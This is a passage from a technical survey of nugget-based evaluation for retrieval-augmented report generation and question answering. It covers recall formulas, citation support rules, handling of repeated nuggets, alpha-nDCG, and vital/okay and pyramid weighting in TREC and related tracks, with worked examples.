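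Under this rule, a report can also lose a nugget because of an unrelated detail. If a sentence correctly reports the fault-line theory but adds a date that the article doesn't mention, the article only partially supports the sentence. The report then gets no credit for the nugget, although a reader could confirm the theory in the article.

Judging errors also accumulate with each citation. If its mistakes are independent, a judge that recognises 81.4 percent of good citations would pass a sentence with two good citations about 66 percent of the time, and one with three about 54 percent. A writer who adds more good evidence therefore runs a greater risk of losing the nugget.

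It is hard to tell how much the rule about multiple citations lowered participants' scores. The short multilingual reports from China's Central South University averaged 3.4 citations per sentence, and the team's best run reached a coverage of only 0.036. But extractive_rag had about 1.7 citations per sentence and still came second. The run with the highest coverage came from a team that averaged exactly one, so the rule can hardly have affected it. Fewer than a third of that run's sentences had full support, which suggests that it lost many nuggets because of bad citations. The German research centre DFKI was the most extreme case, submitting each report as a single "sentence" with an average of 50 citations to about 38 different articles. Such a report could earn a nugget only if every cited article supported the entire report.

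The Rag4Reports contest offers some evidence of how much the citation requirement affects the final ranking. Entrants wrote software to reproduce the human ranking of RAGTIME's systems. The best entry, by Tran and colleagues, used a small language model to check whether the first article cited for each passage supported it. The software ignored other citations and did not check for nuggets, yet its ranking had a tau of 0.558 with the human one. On practice data, its tau with a ranking by nugget coverage alone was only 0.245, barely better than ranking reports by length. Tran and colleagues think it won because the official ranking emphasizes citations so much. They warn that the entries used different models and prompts and that there was only one test set.

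Citation quality affects RAGTIME's combined score twice, through sentence support and through coverage. This is reasonable if the aim is to reward reports that readers can verify, but it makes coverage a poor guide to how much of the required information a report contains. RAGTIME's assessors recorded whether a sentence mentioned a nugget separately from whether its citations supported it, so the organisers could publish coverage with and without the citation requirement. Comparing the two scores would show how much a system loses by leaving facts out and how much by citing them badly.

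## Computing recall and counting repeated nuggets

Once an assessor has judged the matches and citations, computing recall takes a single division. The calculation becomes complicated only when a report repeats a nugget or the nugget list contains the same fact twice.

### The general formula

Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, give each nugget a weight, *w*, for its importance. They add up the weights of the nuggets that a response matches and divide by the weights of all the nuggets on the list. Multiplying each weight by a match credit, *c*, between 0 and 1, extends the formula to evaluations that allow partial matches. For a list of *n* nuggets,

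recall = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

ARGUE's recall is the simplest case. Every nugget has a weight of 1, and it earns a credit of 1 if the report answers its question correctly with a supporting citation, and 0 otherwise. Mayfield and colleagues use the number of distinct nuggets that the assessor identified as the denominator.

Other evaluations change the weights or the credit. The main score in the RAG track gives okay nuggets a weight of 0, which removes them from both sums. Half credit sets *c* to 0.5 for a partial match. Li and colleagues describe a method in which a language model rates how well a report addresses each nugget from 0 to 5. Dividing that rating by 5 would turn it into a credit.

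A report can convey the same nugget in several sentences, but the formula allows only one credit per nugget. Usually, the sentence that best conveys the nugget determines that credit. Lawrie and colleagues define recall in the NeuCLIR pilot as the share of nugget questions that at least one sentence answers correctly, so further correct answers to the same question do not increase recall.

### The film report

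Mayfield and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a 16-sentence report on *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame*. Their nugget list has five questions, given here in shortened form:

1. When did *Avatar* first become the highest-grossing film? (2010)
2. When did *Endgame* take the record? (2019)
3. What did the studio do to *Endgame* to get there? (It added footage.)
4. When did *Avatar* regain the record? (2021)
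5. What event put it back on top? (A re-release in China)

The table paraphrases the sentences and shows how each one scored.

| No. | What the sentence states | Article cited | Result | Nugget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both films are among the highest-grossing ever | none | Ignored: needs no citation | |
| 2 | *Endgame* overtook *Avatar*, earning $2.787 billion | 12 | Ignored: not on the list | |
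| 3 | The announcement came in July 2019 | 13 | Rewarded | 2 |
| 4 | Marvel used several strategies to bring audiences back | none | Ignored: needs no citation | |
| 5 | One was a re-release with extra content | none | Ignored: repeated claim | |
| 6 | Marvel's president confirmed the plans | 101 | Ignored: not on the list | |
| 7 | The new version had extra scenes after the credits | 14 | Rewarded | 3 |
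| 8 | The aim was to attract old and new audiences | none | Ignored: repeated claim | |
| 9 | *Avatar* also made a comeback | none | Ignored: needs no citation | |
| 10 | Its re-release in China took $8 million in one day | 2 | Rewarded | 5 |
| 11 | The re-release in China put *Avatar* back on top | 1 | Rewarded | 5 |
| 12 | The pandemic had delayed new films, which made room for the re-release | 2 | Rewarded | 5 |
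| 13 | Each film held the record at some point | none | Ignored: needs no citation | |
| 14 | Marvel re-released *Endgame* with extra content | none | Ignored: repeated claim | |
| 15 | *Avatar* benefited from the re-release trend in China | none | Ignored: repeated claim | |
| 16 | These steps aimed to raise revenue | none | Ignored: needs no citation | |

The precision calculation excludes 11 of the 16 sentences, and the other five are all rewarded. Precision is therefore 5/(16 − 11), or 1.0. Three of the five rewarded sentences convey nugget 5, so the report conveys only nuggets 2, 3 and 5. The credits for the five nuggets are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and recall is 3/5, or 0.6.

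If each of the five sentences had counted towards recall, the report would have scored 5/5 without giving either of the years in which *Avatar* took first place. Two more sentences about the re-release in China would have raised the score to 7/5, but a share cannot exceed 1.

The marking of sentence 5 is debatable. ARGUE penalises an uncited claim the first time it occurs and ignores it after that. No earlier sentence mentions extra content, so on a strict reading sentence 5 should be penalised, which lowers precision to 5/6, or 0.83. Recall stays at 0.6 because an uncited sentence can't earn a nugget.

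### Where the once-only rule comes from

The assessors in the 2003 pilot already marked a nugget only once if a system returned it several times. Voorhees prints a marked response to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" with five text fragments. Two call Reeve an actor, two mention the riding accident, and one mentions the activism. The assessor marked three of the six listed nuggets, whereas counting every mention would have given five. Recall would be 3/6 with equal weights, but Voorhees reports 2/3 because only three of the six nuggets were vital and the response contained two of those.

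The 2004 track kept the rule and, Voorhees reports, instructed assessors to mark an arbitrary match when a response matched a nugget more than once, leaving the others unmarked. This was harmless because any match earned the credit, but it would be unsafe in an evaluation that also checks citations. Suppose a report gives the year of *Avatar*'s return twice, once with a bad citation and once with a good one. An assessor who marked only the badly cited sentence would deny the report a nugget it had earned. The assessor has to check every match and give the credit if any of them qualifies.

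The same track treated repeats more harshly in its list questions, such as one about the countries where the Hale-Bopp comet was visible. When a system returned equivalent answers, the assessor marked one of them as distinct. Recall was the number of correct, distinct answers divided by the number of known answers, and precision was the same number divided by the number of answers returned. Suppose there are eight known countries, and a system returns four of them, a second spelling of one of those four, and one wrong country. Its recall is 4/8, or 0.5, and its precision is 4/6, or 0.67, because the repeated country lowers precision as much as the wrong one does.

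### Four kinds of repetition

In ARGUE, the effect of a repetition depends on whether it occurs in the report's sentences, in its citations or on the nugget list.

| Repetition | Effect on recall | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| One nugget in several sentences | The nugget counts once | Every properly cited sentence counts |
| Several citations for one nugget in a sentence | The nugget counts once | The sentence counts once |
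| Several nuggets in one sentence | Every nugget counts | The sentence counts once |
| Near-duplicate nuggets on the list | One fact counts twice | None |

Sentences 10 to 12 of the film report are a typical case of one nugget repeated across several sentences. Sentences that repeat a nugget can still add information. Here, one adds the day's takings and another adds the effect of the pandemic. Neither detail is on the nugget list, so recall is the same as if the report had stated the bare fact three times.

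Mayfield and colleagues treat several citations in a sentence as one if they support the same nugget. The model film report cites seven articles for *Endgame* taking the record, and it gets credit for one nugget, the same as if it had cited one article.

Extra citations can still lower a report's score under RAGTIME's stricter rule. The last sentence of the model report cites eight articles for *Avatar* regaining the record in 2021, but the nugget list links only six of them to that year. In RAGTIME, the sentence would earn nothing if either of the other two articles failed to support it, so even a careful human author could lose a nugget this way.

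Some evaluations also score the citations themselves, so they need a rule for sentences with more than one. Mayfield and colleagues suggest averaging within each sentence first if all sentences should count equally, or pooling all the citations if the aim is to measure citation accuracy. If one sentence has a single good citation and another has one good citation and three bad ones, averaging by sentence gives (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.63, while pooling gives 2/5, or 0.4.

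One sentence can earn several nuggets. The film list links article 1 to the years 2010, 2019 and 2021 and to the re-release in China. A one-sentence report could therefore read, "*Avatar* set the record in 2010, lost it to *Avengers: Endgame* in 2019 and regained it in 2021 after a re-release in China." With a citation to article 1, it would earn four nuggets and a recall of 0.8, which is higher than the recall of the 16-sentence report.

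Packing facts into one sentence is risky, however, because assessors judge the support for the whole sentence. If the sentence gave 2012 instead of 2010, article 1 would no longer support all of it, and the report would lose all four nuggets. If the facts were in four separate sentences, the same mistake would lose the report only one nugget.

Lin and Demner-Fushman print the TREC nugget list for AARP, an American organisation for older people, in which two of the nine entries state the same fact: "Receives millions for product endorsements" and "Receives millions from product endorsements". The assessor had marked both as okay, so the duplicate could not affect the official recall, which counted only vital nuggets. It could only inflate the length allowance of a response that mentioned the endorsements.

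Listing the endorsement income twice would affect scores in an evaluation where every nugget has a weight of 1. Suppose one response conveys the endorsement income and three other facts, and another conveys four facts but not the endorsement income. With the duplicate on the list, the first scores 5/9, or 0.56, and the second 4/9, or 0.44. With the two entries merged, both score 4/8, or 0.5.

Duplicates are harder to notice when the wording differs. The RAG track's language model was instructed to avoid redundancy, but it drafted such a pair for the African rulers query. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* prints the full list, which has one nugget about rulers who "waged wars to capture more slaves" and another about rulers who "captured slaves from raids and wars". Both are among the nine vital nuggets, so an answer that described these wars could earn 2/9, or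 0.22, for nearly a single idea. If the two were merged, it would earn 1/8, or 0.13.

People can catch such cases when they review a draft. Pradeep and colleagues report that NIST's assessors could add, delete or combine nuggets, and that the edited lists averaged 14 nuggets, down from 30 in each draft. The share of that reduction due to removing duplicates is unknown.

### Repeats can raise precision

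A repeated nugget adds nothing to recall, which counts nuggets, but it can still improve precision, which counts sentences. The film report doesn't show this because its precision is already perfect. If it had one more sentence, saying that *Endgame* returned to cinemas in 40 countries and citing an article that doesn't mention this, precision would be 5/6, or 0.83. Without the repeats in sentences 11 and 12, it would be 3/4, or 0.75. Recall is 0.6 in both versions.

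The repeats therefore make the report look more accurate, although it contains the same false claim and the same three nuggets. They also raise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.67 to 0.70. If the system also added citations to sentences 14 and 15, which repeat nuggets 3 and 5 without any, those sentences would be rewarded instead of ignored, and precision would rise to 7/8, or 0.88.

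Limits on report length reduce this problem. To raise precision from 3/4 to 0.95 by repetition alone, a report would need 16 extra sentences. The film request allows 2,000 characters, and the sample reports of about that length that Lawrie and colleagues released before the NeuCLIR pilot averaged only 15 to 17 sentences. Repeats also take up room that missing nuggets could fill. If the film report had used sentences 11 and 12 to give the two missing years, with good citations, its precision would still be 5/6 and its recall would be 1.0. Repetition is therefore useful mainly when a system has no new nuggets left to report.

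Researchers also use other measures alongside recall, which differ in how they treat repeats. *Insider Knowledge* reports the share of sentences that contain a nugget, as well as nugget density, the number of nuggets covered divided by the number of sentences. Dietz and colleagues report sentence novelty, the share of sentences that introduce new relevant information. The next table shows these measures for the film report with the unsupported sentence added.

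| Measure | With sentences 11 and 12 | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nugget recall | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| ARGUE's sentence precision | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Share of sentences with a nugget | 5/17 = 0.29 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| Nugget density | 3/17 = 0.18 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| Sentence novelty | 3/17 = 0.18 | 3/15 = 0.20 |

Only density and novelty fall when a report repeats itself. They give the same result here because no sentence introduces more than one new nugget, but the one-sentence report that earns four nuggets has a density of 4 and a novelty of 1. Both also fall when a report includes an introduction or a conclusion, which ARGUE ignores by design, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the report is repetitive.

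### Shrinking credit in ranked lists

Alpha-nDCG, a search evaluation measure, gives a repeated nugget some credit, but less each time. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) introduced it for ranked lists of documents.

Its reasoning starts from the possibility of error. Clarke and colleagues assume that when an assessor judges that a document contains a nugget, the document really contains it with probability α. A reader who has seen one such document therefore still lacks the nugget with probability 1 − α. After *r* such documents, that probability is (1 − α)*ʳ*. The next document with the same nugget is useful only to a reader who still lacks it, so that is the credit it gets:

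gain of a document = the sum of (1 − α)*ʳ* over the nuggets it contains,

where *r* is the number of higher-ranked documents that contain the nugget. With α = 0.5, the first occurrence earns 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. With α = 0, every occurrence earns full credit. With α = 1, only the first earns anything, which is the once-only rule.

Their example is a search for "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)". The nuggets are answers to six questions from a TREC question series, on topics such as the company's ships and its private island. The search returned ten articles, and the last two answered none of the questions.

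| Rank | What the article answers | Gain with α = 0.5 | Gain with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two questions, both new | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Who tried to take over NCL (second time) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Who tried to take over NCL (third time) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Two questions, both new | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | The names of ships (second time) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | The private island, new | 1 | 1 |
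| 8 | The names of ships (third time) | 0.25 | 0 |

The gains in the last column add up to 5. Dividing by the six questions gives 5/6, or 0.83, which is the nugget recall of the whole list.

Alpha-nDCG adds two steps, because the order of search results matters. It divides the gain at rank *k* by log₂(1 + *k*), so lower-ranked articles count for less. It then divides the total by the total for the best possible order of the same articles. For the top three results with α = 0.5, the discounted gains are 2, 0.315 and 0.125, which add up to 2.44. The best order would start with the articles now at ranks 1, 5 and 7, whose gains of 2, 2 and 1 add up to 3.76 after discounting. The score is 2.44/3.76, or 0.65. It would be 0.83 with α = 0 and 0.53 with α = 1, so this list's score depends heavily on the penalty for repeats.

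The credit given to repeated nuggets can also change which method a researcher prefers. Clarke and colleagues tested pseudo-relevance feedback, in which search software assumes its first results are relevant and uses them to expand the query. They used 75 queries with an average of 17 nuggets each. When repeats earned full credit, both versions of the technique did better than ordinary search. At α = 0.5 the improvement disappeared, and at higher values the technique did slightly worse than ordinary search, though not significantly. This is probably because the expanded query finds more articles like the first results.

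Clarke and colleagues give three reasons for not cutting the credit for a repeated nugget to zero, and these partly apply to reports. Judgments can be wrong, a second document may add different details about the same nugget, and repetition may make a reader more confident that a fact is correct. The second reason applies to sentences 10 to 12 of the film report, which add different details.

Even so, shrinking credit would be a poor replacement for the once-only rule in nugget recall. With α = 0.5, the total credit for a nugget approaches 2 as a report keeps repeating it. A report that states three nuggets three times each would earn 3 × 1.75 = 5.25 points, more than the 5 points for a report that states all five nuggets once. This is less of a problem for ranked lists, because alpha-nDCG compares lists that stop at the same rank, where a new nugget always earns more than a repeated one.

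Researchers still use alpha-nDCG to evaluate search. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) sets α to 0.5 and gives each part of a question a weight, which makes the gain a ranked-list counterpart of the general recall formula. *FreshStack* (2025), a benchmark for searching technical documents, reports alpha-nDCG together with coverage, the share of a question's nuggets found in the top results. Coverage counts each nugget once, even if several documents contain it.

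### Nuggets with several answers

A report can also repeat itself within a single ARGUE nugget that has several answers. If the assessor has joined the answers with OR, any after the first are repeats. For example, a report that gives the year of *Endgame*'s record in one sentence and the month in another earns one nugget. A report that gives both accepted dates, 20 July and 21 July, also earns one, although it leaves the reader unsure which is right.

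The answers to an AND nugget can appear in different sentences. Walden and colleagues explain that Auto-ARGUE checks each sentence for answers, then combines the results across the whole report before deciding whether to credit the nugget. A report on the African rulers could therefore name war captives in one sentence, criminals in another and debtors in a third, and receive credit for a nugget that requires all three.

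Suppose a list has ten nuggets, and one of them is a question about whom the rulers sold. The answer has three groups. A report names two of them and conveys five of the other nine nuggets. Its recall depends on how the assessor set up the question.

| Treatment of the three groups | Credit for the groups | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One nugget, any answer is enough (OR) | 1 of 1 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Three separate nuggets | 2 of 3 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
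| One nugget, credit for the share of answers given | 0.67 of 1 | 5.67/10 = 0.57 |
| One nugget, all answers needed (AND) | 0 of 1 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

ARGUE's recall gives no partial credit, so it does not allow the third treatment, although the general formula does. Separate nuggets distinguish a report that names two groups from one that names none or all three, but they also give the question about groups three times the weight of any other question.

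Combining answers across sentences can also help when no single sentence conveys a nugget, such as the exchange of slaves for firearms. The assessor could ask what the rulers gave and what they received, and require both answers. A report that mentioned the captives and the guns in different sentences would then get credit for the nugget, even if it never connected the two. The method therefore suits lists of items better than relationships.

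### Averaging over requests

A run's score is an average over requests, so a nugget on a short list affects it more than a nugget on a long one, even if every weight in the formula is 1. With *Q* requests, a nugget on a list of *n* adds 1/(*Q* × *n*) to the run's score. Walden and colleagues describe the NeuCLIR data as 21 requests with 10 to 20 nuggets each. One more nugget raises a run's average by 0.0048 if it is on a list of ten, and by half as much if it is on a list of twenty. A duplicate or a wrong judgment therefore also distorts the score more on a short list.

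Evaluators also have to decide how to handle a request with no score. In 2004, assessors accidentally left one of the 65 final questions, about the agouti, unjudged. Voorhees removed it and averaged over the other 64. Counting it as zero would have multiplied every run's average by 64/65, lowering the scores without changing the ranking.

If a system fails to deliver a report, evaluators should score that request as zero. Skipping it would let a system improve its average by refusing the requests it handles worst. For example, if a run averages 0.40 on 20 requests and returns nothing for another, its average is 0.38 if the missing report counts as zero and 0.40 if the request is skipped.

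## Which nuggets count, and for how much

A report on Christopher Reeve that leaves out his riding accident is worse than one that leaves out his autobiography, but a plain count of nuggets penalizes both omissions equally. Evaluators have tried to correct this by labelling some nuggets essential, counting how many people consider a nugget essential, and giving nuggets points for importance.

### Vital nuggets, okay nuggets and the "don't care" rule

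In the 2003 pilot, Voorhees asked assessors to review each finished list and mark as vital the nuggets that a definition must contain to be good. In later evaluations, the rest are called okay nuggets. Dang, Lin and Kelly (2006), in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*, describe these as interesting enough to be acceptable in a good response but not necessary for one.

Voorhees argues that a system should lose credit for omitting a vital nugget or returning material that is not on the list. She treats okay nuggets as a "don't care" condition, meaning that they should neither help nor hurt the system. Recall therefore ignores okay nuggets, while the length allowance, the amount of text a response may use without penalty, grows with both vital and okay nuggets.

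The table shows the list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" with the assessor's labels and the marks for the sample response.

| Nugget | Label | In the response |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | vital | yes |
| Accident | vital | yes |
| Treatment/therapy | vital | no |
| Spinal cord injury activist | okay | yes |
| Written an autobiography | okay | no |
| Human embryo research activist | okay | no |

The response conveys two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall is 2/3. Leaving out Reeve's activism would not change its recall, but replacing it with a mention of the treatment would raise recall to 1. A response that conveyed all three okay nuggets and none of the vital ones would score zero, even though it covered half the list.

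### When one nugget decides the score

Lin and Demner-Fushman object that the labels make scores change abruptly. If a list has only one vital nugget, recall can only be 0 or 1. Their example is a 2005 question about the F16 fighter aircraft, whose only vital nugget was "First F16s built in 1974". A response without that fact scored zero, however much else it explained. They argue that luck often determines whether a system returns one particular fact, and an assessor's mistake about that fact changes the whole score.

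In each of the three years studied, about a quarter of the questions had only one or two vital nuggets. The last column of the table counts the questions whose median score across all submitted runs was zero.

| Year | Questions | One vital nugget | Two vital nuggets | Median score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 50 | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| 2004 | 64 | 2 | 15 | 41 |
| 2005 | 75 | 5 | 16 | 44 |

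A median of zero means that at least half the runs scored zero. The official score combined recall with length and was zero whenever recall was zero, so on those questions a run with five okay nuggets and nothing else ranked no higher than a run with none. This makes it hard to know whether the systems were that bad or the measure was too coarse to separate them.

Lin and Demner-Fushman raise two further problems. Nobody had found a reliable way to predict which facts an assessor would call vital, so developers had little to guide them. Researchers also judge an evaluation's stability by how much its scores vary, and a large number of zeros reduces that variation, making the evaluation look more stable than it is.

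### From summary pyramids to nugget pyramids

Their solution came from research on summaries. In Nenkova and Passonneau's pyramid method, several people summarise the same articles, and annotators then identify summary content units, pieces of content that different summaries may word differently. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that express it. For example, four summaries contain sentences about the Lockerbie bombing that all convey that two Libyans were officially accused, so that unit has a weight of 4, while a detail that only one person included has a weight of 1. People tend to agree on a few facts and differ on many others, so the units form a pyramid with the heaviest at the top. A good summary should use units from the top before lower ones.

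*The Pyramid Method*, by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, starts from the observation that summaries with different content can be equally good and informative, and it uses that variation as evidence of how much each content unit matters.

Lin and Demner-Fushman kept the idea of weighting by agreement but made it take much less work. In their nugget pyramid, several people label each nugget on one assessor's existing list as vital or okay, so nobody has to write extra summaries or nuggets. A nugget's weight is the number of people who call it vital, divided by the highest such number on that list, so the heaviest nugget always has a weight of 1. Recall is the total weight of the nuggets in the response divided by the total weight of all the nuggets on the list.

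Suppose five people label a list of three nuggets, and four of them call the first vital, two the second and none the third. Dividing each count by the largest gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, which are easier to read than the counts. A response that conveys only the second nugget has a recall of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The raw counts give the same recall, 2/6, because the scaling always cancels out.

For AARP, the American organisation for older people, Lin and Demner-Fushman combined ten sets of labels, with this result:

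| Nugget | Original label | Pyramid weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest seniors organization | vital | 1.0 |
| Membership eligibility is 50+ | vital | 0.9 |
| 30+ million members | vital | 0.8 |
| Largest dues paying organization | vital | 0.7 |
| Most of its work done by volunteers | okay | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research & education | okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions for product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
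| Receives millions from product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
| Abbreviated name to attract boomers | okay | 0.0 |

The weights add up to 3.9. The next table compares four invented responses under equal weights, the vital-only rule and the pyramid.

| What the response conveys | Equal weights | Vital only | Pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four vital nuggets | 4/9 = 0.44 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3.4/3.9 = 0.87 |
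| Largest seniors organization, eligibility at 50 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.9/3.9 = 0.49 |
| 30 million members, largest dues paying organization | 2/9 = 0.22 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1.5/3.9 = 0.38 |
| Volunteers, research spending, endorsement income | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0/4 = 0.00 | 0.5/3.9 = 0.13 |

With equal weights, the last response gets the same score as the first, which is hard to defend. The vital-only rule separates them but gives the last response a score of zero. Pyramid weighting gives it a little credit and also separates the two middle responses.

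The duplicate entry about endorsement income did not affect the official recall. With pyramid weights, however, the two entries have a weight of 0.1 each, so together they count as much as the nugget about volunteers.

### What nine more assessors changed

To test the idea, Lin and Demner-Fushman recruited nine people, some graduate students in library science and computer science and others volunteers from the question-answering community. Each labelled every nugget on the 2003, 2004 and 2005 lists, working quickly from the questions and lists without seeing any articles. With NIST's labels, this made ten sets. Lin and Demner-Fushman then rescored all the submitted runs (54 in 2003, 63 in 2004 and 72 in 2005) and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

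| Year | Official labels against each of the nine new assessors (average tau) | Ten-person pyramid against each of the ten assessors (average tau) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.896 | 0.936 |
| 2004 | 0.920 | 0.941 |
| 2005 | 0.884 | 0.927 |

The improvement is statistically significant in every year. For the 54 runs of 2003, which make 1,431 pairs, the average number of pairs in a different order falls from about 74 to about 46. Part of the gain arises because each person's labels supply a tenth of the votes in the pyramid they are compared with, so the pyramid should agree better with those labels than with labels from someone who did not contribute to it.

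Most of the gain in agreement came from adding a second assessor, which raised the average tau significantly. Lin and Demner-Fushman found no significant differences among larger pyramids. They concede that the gain in agreement alone might not justify the extra work.

Using more assessors reduced the number of questions with a median of zero, from 22 to 17 in 2003 with four or more assessors, from 41 to 23 in 2004 with seven or more, and from 44 to 27 in 2005 with nine or more. Adding assessors beyond about five, the number Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend, made little further difference. But 67 of the original 107 questions still had a median of zero. Lin and Demner-Fushman attribute these to the systems, which often returned nothing that any assessor considered vital. If they are right, the labels caused a bit more than a third of the zero medians.

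The method also gives no weight to a fact that the original assessor overlooked. Adding assessors doesn't help, because they vote on a fixed list. Nenkova and Passonneau's method is less prone to this problem because each additional summary can introduce new content. Lin and Demner-Fushman accept this limit in exchange for a much quicker procedure.

### The 2006 trial

TREC tried nugget pyramids on a large scale in 2006. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) reports the results for 75 questions and 59 runs. Eight people supplied nine sets of labels, because the assessor who had written each list labelled it again later. The official score in the main task still used only the original labels, and NIST calculated pyramid scores alongside it.

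One question was about the marriage of Britain's Prince Edward. The table shows its six nuggets, the two sets of labels the list's author gave them, and how many of the nine votes for each were "vital".

| Nugget | Author's original label | Author's later label | Vital votes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They married in St George's Chapel, Windsor | vital | vital | 6 | 1.00 |
| The Queen named them Earl and Countess of Wessex | okay | okay | 4 | 0.67 |
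| The couple had a long courtship | vital | okay | 3 | 0.50 |
| The Queen was delighted with the match | okay | okay | 3 | 0.50 |
| All the marriages of Edward's siblings ended in divorce | okay | okay | 2 | 0.33 |
| Edward arranged for William to look more cheerful in a photo | okay | okay | 0 | 0.00 |

The author later changed one label, so under the vital-only rule, a response that mentions only the long courtship would have a recall of 1/2 with the original labels and 0 with the later ones. Its pyramid recall is 0.5/3, or 0.17. A response about the titles and the Queen's delight would score zero with either set of the author's labels, but 1.17/3, or 0.39, with the pyramid. Four people thought the titles were vital, so the zero seems to depend more on who did the labelling than on the quality of the response.

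Of all the responses to individual questions, 16.4 percent scored zero with the original labels but above zero with the pyramid. A significance test also distinguished more of the 1,711 pairs formed by the 59 runs with the pyramid scores (617) than with the original scores (557). The labelling took each assessor a couple of hours.

The overall results changed little, however. When Dang and Lin averaged each run's scores over all 75 questions, the two methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.987, where 1 means the two sets of scores fit a straight line perfectly. For individual questions it was 0.870. The extra assessors add little for someone who only wants to know which system is better on average, but they are more useful to a developer studying single answers.

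### Does anybody have the average opinion?

Dang and Lin raise an objection to their own method. The original labels show what one real person wanted, whereas the pyramid represents a "mythical average user" whose weights may not match any real person's view. Evaluators of search systems have long relied on one person's judgment, and they expect systems to cope with differences between people rather than averaging those differences away.

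To preserve individual judgments, Dang and Lin tested an alternative to the pyramid. They scored each response separately with each person's labels and then averaged the scores. This gives everyone equal influence, whereas in the pyramid somebody who calls many nuggets vital casts more votes and so has more influence on the result.

The two methods can give nearly the same score. On the Prince Edward list, a response that mentions only St George's Chapel has a pyramid recall of 1/3, or 0.33, while the average of its separate recalls from the nine sets of labels is 0.35. Those recalls range from 0, for the three sets that do not treat the chapel as vital, to 1, for the author's later set, in which it is the only vital nugget. In the full 2006 data, the final scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.985 for individual questions and 0.996 for whole runs.

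The methods still rest on different assumptions about importance. The pyramid's is that some facts are interesting whoever is asking, while averaging over people requires only that particular readers want particular facts. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for a report request with a named reader, such as an archaeologist planning fieldwork. The votes of eight people with other interests would be a poor guide to what the archaeologist needs.

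Dang and Lin also considered asking each person to rate nuggets on a finer scale than vital or okay, but rejected this because choosing between two labels is much faster.

### Vital nuggets in the RAG track

The 2024 RAG track went back to two labels and one assessor. Its main score, which Pradeep and colleagues call "Vital Strict", is the number of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports divided by the number of vital nuggets on the list. A second score, "All Strict", uses the same matching rule but counts every nugget on the list equally. The assessors saw the language model's draft nuggets without any indication of importance and chose the labels themselves.

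All Strict and Vital Strict scores can differ widely. On the five edited nuggets for the African rulers query, the sample answer scores 1/5 on All Strict but 1/1 on Vital Strict, because the only nugget it conveys is also the only vital one.

The old objection that scores jump suddenly is now weaker. NIST's assessors labelled about 60 percent of their nuggets vital, which is eight or nine on an average list of 14, so one disputed match moves the score by about 0.12 rather than by 0.5 or 1. Systems have also improved. The assessors found that answers fully supported about a third of all nuggets, so answers that miss every vital nugget should be much rarer than in 2004.

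When so many nuggets are vital, the label also does less to distinguish central facts from the rest. An answer can miss a central fact and lose no more credit than it would for missing any of seven other vital nuggets. The share of nuggets labeled vital was even higher when a language model chose the labels, at 72.5 percent over all 301 requests.

The vital-only score was still in use in 2025. A team from NIT Agartala in India reported a "Strict Vital Score" of 0.19 in NIST's *Proceedings* for the track. Upadhyay and colleagues also applied the labels to parts of the request. They used models to split each long narrative into sub-narratives and instructed them to mark each one as vital or okay, using almost the same definitions as for facts.

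### The rubrics of the DRAGUN track

The DRAGUN track on news articles uses three levels of importance for the questions in its answer key, which Zhang and colleagues call a rubric. Each question belongs to one of these levels:

| Label | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Have to Know | Essential for judging the article, and might change the reader's view of it | 4 |
| Good to Know | Important context that makes the reader more confident | 2 |
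| Nice to Know | Helpful background that would not affect most readers' trust | 1 |

For each of the 30 articles, three assessors separately researched its trustworthiness on the open web, using any tools they liked, and each wrote a rubric. The guidelines told them to look into the publisher's reputation, the author's background and possible agenda, the main claims and statistics, and the wider context. Each question had to cover a single aspect and could not imply a verdict on the article, and each answer needed at least one supporting web page. One of the three, the primary assessor, then merged the rubrics into a final list of at most ten questions. The 30 final rubrics average 7.9 questions and 18.4 answers.

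The assessors did this while the teams were still preparing their runs, so the rubrics do not depend on what the systems found. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage over drawing nuggets from pooled results. The drawback is that the collection the systems search may not contain some of the answers.

To score a report, DRAGUN divides each question's points equally among its answers. A fully supported answer earns its whole share, and a partly supported one earns half of it. The score is the points earned divided by the total points in the rubric.

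The question "What is The Verge?" is about the news site that published one of the articles. It is worth 4 points and has three answers, so each answer is worth 1.33 points. Suppose the rubric also has a 2-point question and a 1-point question, each with one answer, for a total of 7 points. A report that fully describes The Verge's business and ownership, one of the three answers, earns 1.33 points. If it also answers the 2-point question and nothing else, it scores (1.33 + 2)/7, or 0.48.

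In this example, the answer to the Good to Know question earns more than an answer to the Have to Know question because each question's points are divided among its answers. An assessor therefore can't make a question count for more by writing more answers for it, as can happen with a plain count of nuggets. But a report can earn more for finding a single piece of context than for finding one of several essential facts. An assessor who considers one answer decisive has to give it a question of its own.

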